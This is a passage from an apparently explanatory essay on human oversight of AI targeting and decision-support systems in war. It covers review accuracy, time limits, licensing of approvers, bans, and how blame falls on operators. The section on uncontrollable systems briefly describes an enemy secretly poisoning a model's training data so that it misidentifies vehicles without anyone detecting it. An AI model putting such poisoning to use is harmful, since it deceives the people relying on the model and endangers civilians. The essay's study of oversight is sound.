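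Even a good interface depends on a competent user. An analyst who can't read a satellite image will commit to a guess and then have no good reason to prefer it to the software's answer.

### When more review lowers accuracy

A person's review often doesn't improve the result, though all these checks assume it does. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them improved performance when the person was better at the task than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better.

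Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer research on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, but did worse than the better of people or AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that people discount the AI's advice when it is right, which is one likely reason for the shortfall. If targeting software becomes more accurate than the officers who check it, requiring more review could cause more mistakes.

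But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and in war some are worse than others. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 950 are right. A reviewer, like the stronger hypothetical one described earlier, rejects 80 per cent of the wrong targets and 10 per cent of the right ones. The reviewer lets 10 wrong targets through and discards 95 real ones, so total mistakes rise from 50 to 105 and accuracy falls from 95 to 89.5 per cent. However, the number of wrongful strikes falls from 50 to 10.

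Most commanders ought to accept that trade for a list of buildings. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles might not, since rejecting a correct warning could lose them the ship. How much review to require therefore depends on which mistake is worse in the given situation, which an average from several hundred experiments can't show.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For instance, software might search the images while an analyst works out what each building is for. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

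### Specialists beside the commander

An armed force could train a few specialists in depth instead of giving everyone basic training. CSET recommends placing "Responsible AI officers" in military units to oversee the use of AI and report incidents, according to BABL AI's *AI in Combat*. Deveraux would add AI technicians to support the operators of autonomous weapons. A headquarters could also keep a *red team*, a group that challenges its own side's assumptions.

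Assigning technical specialists to a headquarters is probably the most realistic way to give it deep expertise, because commanders change posts often and have other subjects to master. Commanders can then rely on the specialists' knowledge, but they still have to ask the right questions and act on unwelcome answers.

Specialists are scarce, and they need time. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, write that good red teams require experienced staff and long preparation. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical case in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer, including where the data came from and whether evidence independent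 of the AI confirms the target, which leaves six seconds to ask and answer each one.

The Cove also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes. But a second person who sees only the first person's summary adds little, and in the flight-simulator experiment, pairs caught no more errors than individuals. Specialist posts are easy to cut, as happened to the civilian-harm teams before Minab.

### Time to decide

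ARI proposes a law that would guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot wait would be exempt. ARI bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, they understand almost nothing, and after about seven, extra time helps less. ARI rightly argues that no amount of training can make up for a window too short to think in.

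Five seconds may be enough to notice a lorry ahead, but not to find out whether a building has become a school. An Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which is four times as long as the rule requires.

ARI's main evidence also comes from Patriot, which the exemption for defensive systems would probably cover. One of its examples is as much about knowledge as about time. After the loss of the British Tornado, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate step. Before the battery shot down the US Navy jet, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently without knowing or remembering that this would make the system fire by itself.

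For decision-support systems, a cap on the number of targets per reviewer would make more sense. At half an hour per target, reviewing a list of 1,000 would take 500 hours, or 50 people working a ten-hour day. That is more than twice as many people as in the 20-person cell that made Maven famous. Armed forces also buy these systems largely for their speed. CSET quotes Admiral Cooper praising tools that cut work from hours or days to seconds.

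Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that oversight fails mainly because of incentives, speed and the volume of targets, and that better precision is worthless if nobody has time to catch errors. But they warn that a country that restrains itself alone may put itself at a military disadvantage without making war more humane, so they want verifiable international commitments. This objection to unilateral restraint is serious for mobile missile launchers, which may fire while someone checks the target, but much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for ten years.

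### A licence that expires

Under a licensing system, nobody could approve an AI-supported strike without passing a test and retaking it regularly. Deveraux proposes something close to this for autonomous weapons, modelled on the US Army's course for joint fires observers, who call in artillery and air strikes. Candidates would study the subject and then complete graded missions in a simulator. CSET also recommends repeated certification of both systems and teams.

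Licensing is training that ends in a test. It would define "appropriate" understanding as a pass mark, and it could require officers to requalify when the software changes. It would also apply to generals, whom courses tend to leave out. Licensing would need a wider legal basis than the Pentagon's current directive, which appears not to cover the people who read Maven's lists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning.

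The main practical drawback of licensing is a shortage of approvers when a war begins. Commanders would press for waivers just when the licence mattered most. Passing the test can also become the goal. In 2014 the US Air Force discovered that dozens of nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency exams, partly because superiors used near-perfect scores to decide promotions.

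*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a more worrying example from aviation, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. All three pilots were licensed. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft stall, and neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor.

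Elish points out that regulators license the pilot and certify the autopilot but do not certify how the two work together. A military licence could avoid this gap by testing officers on the actual system, with their usual team, during an unannounced failure.

### Systems that no training could make controllable

Training can prepare officers only for known faults. If an enemy secretly corrupts a model's training data, the model may misidentify certain vehicles every time, and ARI argues that neither the operator nor the system could detect this as it happened. This limit on training is the best argument for banning some weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and for strict limits on the rest.

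Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without relying on hidden faults. Linda Eggert, whose work Schraagen discusses, argues that programming a weapon now does not give a person control later, when the machine picks one individual rather than another. On this view, machine autonomy is incompatible with human control. Schraagen replies that a weapon whose choices surprised its users would not have been tested properly, and commanders would refuse to use it. This reply works for weapons that engineers can test thoroughly, but for other weapons it is close to a concession that they should be banned.

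Deveraux quotes Leonard Kahn, a philosopher at Loyola University, who says that "there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant". Robert Sparrow adds that the answer often depends on political context. Deveraux replies that these problems arise only when weapons attack people, and that Sparrow himself thinks machines could recognise surrender reliably in some kinds of warfare. The exchange supports a ban on autonomous attacks on people much better than a ban on weapons that attack radars.

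A ban would deprive an armed force of weapons that keep working when an enemy jams communications, which ARI considers the strongest case for autonomy, and the force might face opponents who kept theirs. Legislators have therefore written large exceptions into their proposals. The Debrief describes a bill in Congress that would keep humans responsible for lethal decisions and require the Pentagon to retire, modify or suspend systems that don't comply, but it exempts certain defensive systems, cyber weapons and mines. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a narrower amendment from Senator Mark Kelly against taking humans out of the decision to kill. A worldwide ban is further off because the UN talks work by consensus.

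Prohibition removes the need for expertise only where nobody uses the banned weapon. Elsewhere it may increase that need, because people would have to approve strikes that a machine would otherwise have carried out alone. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Minab strike, which people approved.

### Who takes the blame

Elish named the *moral crumple zone* after the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

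One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had neglected the valves and designers had left out a direct water-level indicator.

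The pattern recurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the victim, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

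Training could expose officers to more blame for failures they couldn't prevent. A commander with a certificate in AI oversight can't tell an inquiry, as an untrained one could, that they had never heard of a program's faults, even if the screen was bad and the deadline impossible. A short course would then give the armed force an excuse. The Navy's announcement about the Gettysburg already tends toward blaming personnel, since it left out the faulty equipment.

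Elish's argument has limits. It concerns how the public and the press assign blame more than what courts decide, and inquiries do not always blame the operator, as the Vincennes case showed. French investigators also listed insufficient training among the causes of the Air France crash, so less training would not have protected those pilots. The better lesson is that armed forces should give anyone they certify to reject targets the time, information and protection from punishment needed to do so.

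### Which remedy fits which failure

| Failure | Remedy most likely to prevent it | Knowledge that someone still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon operates outside its tested conditions | Limits on place, time and target | What the tests covered |
| A reviewer accepts a wrong output without looking | A screen that asks for a judgment first | How to read the raw material |
| A record is out of date, as at Minab | Automatic checks, and staff to act on them | What the checks leave out |
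| Testers know of a fault but crews don't, as with Patriot | A model card; requalification after changes | How to work around the fault |
| There are too many targets to review | A cap for each reviewer | Which targets can wait |
| A reviewer rejects correct advice | Dividing the work; practice with feedback | How reliable the system is here |
| Nobody can predict how the system will fail | Prohibition | How to tell that testing is inadequate |
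| A commander knows the risk and goes ahead | A binding rule or a superior's order | Little beyond the rule itself |

Just Security sorts the dangers that military AI poses to civilians into five groups: unreliable systems, overreliance, tempo and scale, weak accountability, and greater surveillance. Officer education directly addresses overreliance and can help people notice an unreliable system, but it does much less about the other three. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* accordingly lists training as one of four measures, alongside clearer accountability, research on reliability, and standards for what the military buys.

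The remedies also take different amounts of time. The Cove calls officer schooling the slowest part of the system, since a new staff college course takes years to reach commanders. Replacing a target database has also taken years. But a unit can tell its analysts in one afternoon which records nobody has checked, without waiting for a new curriculum, law or screen.
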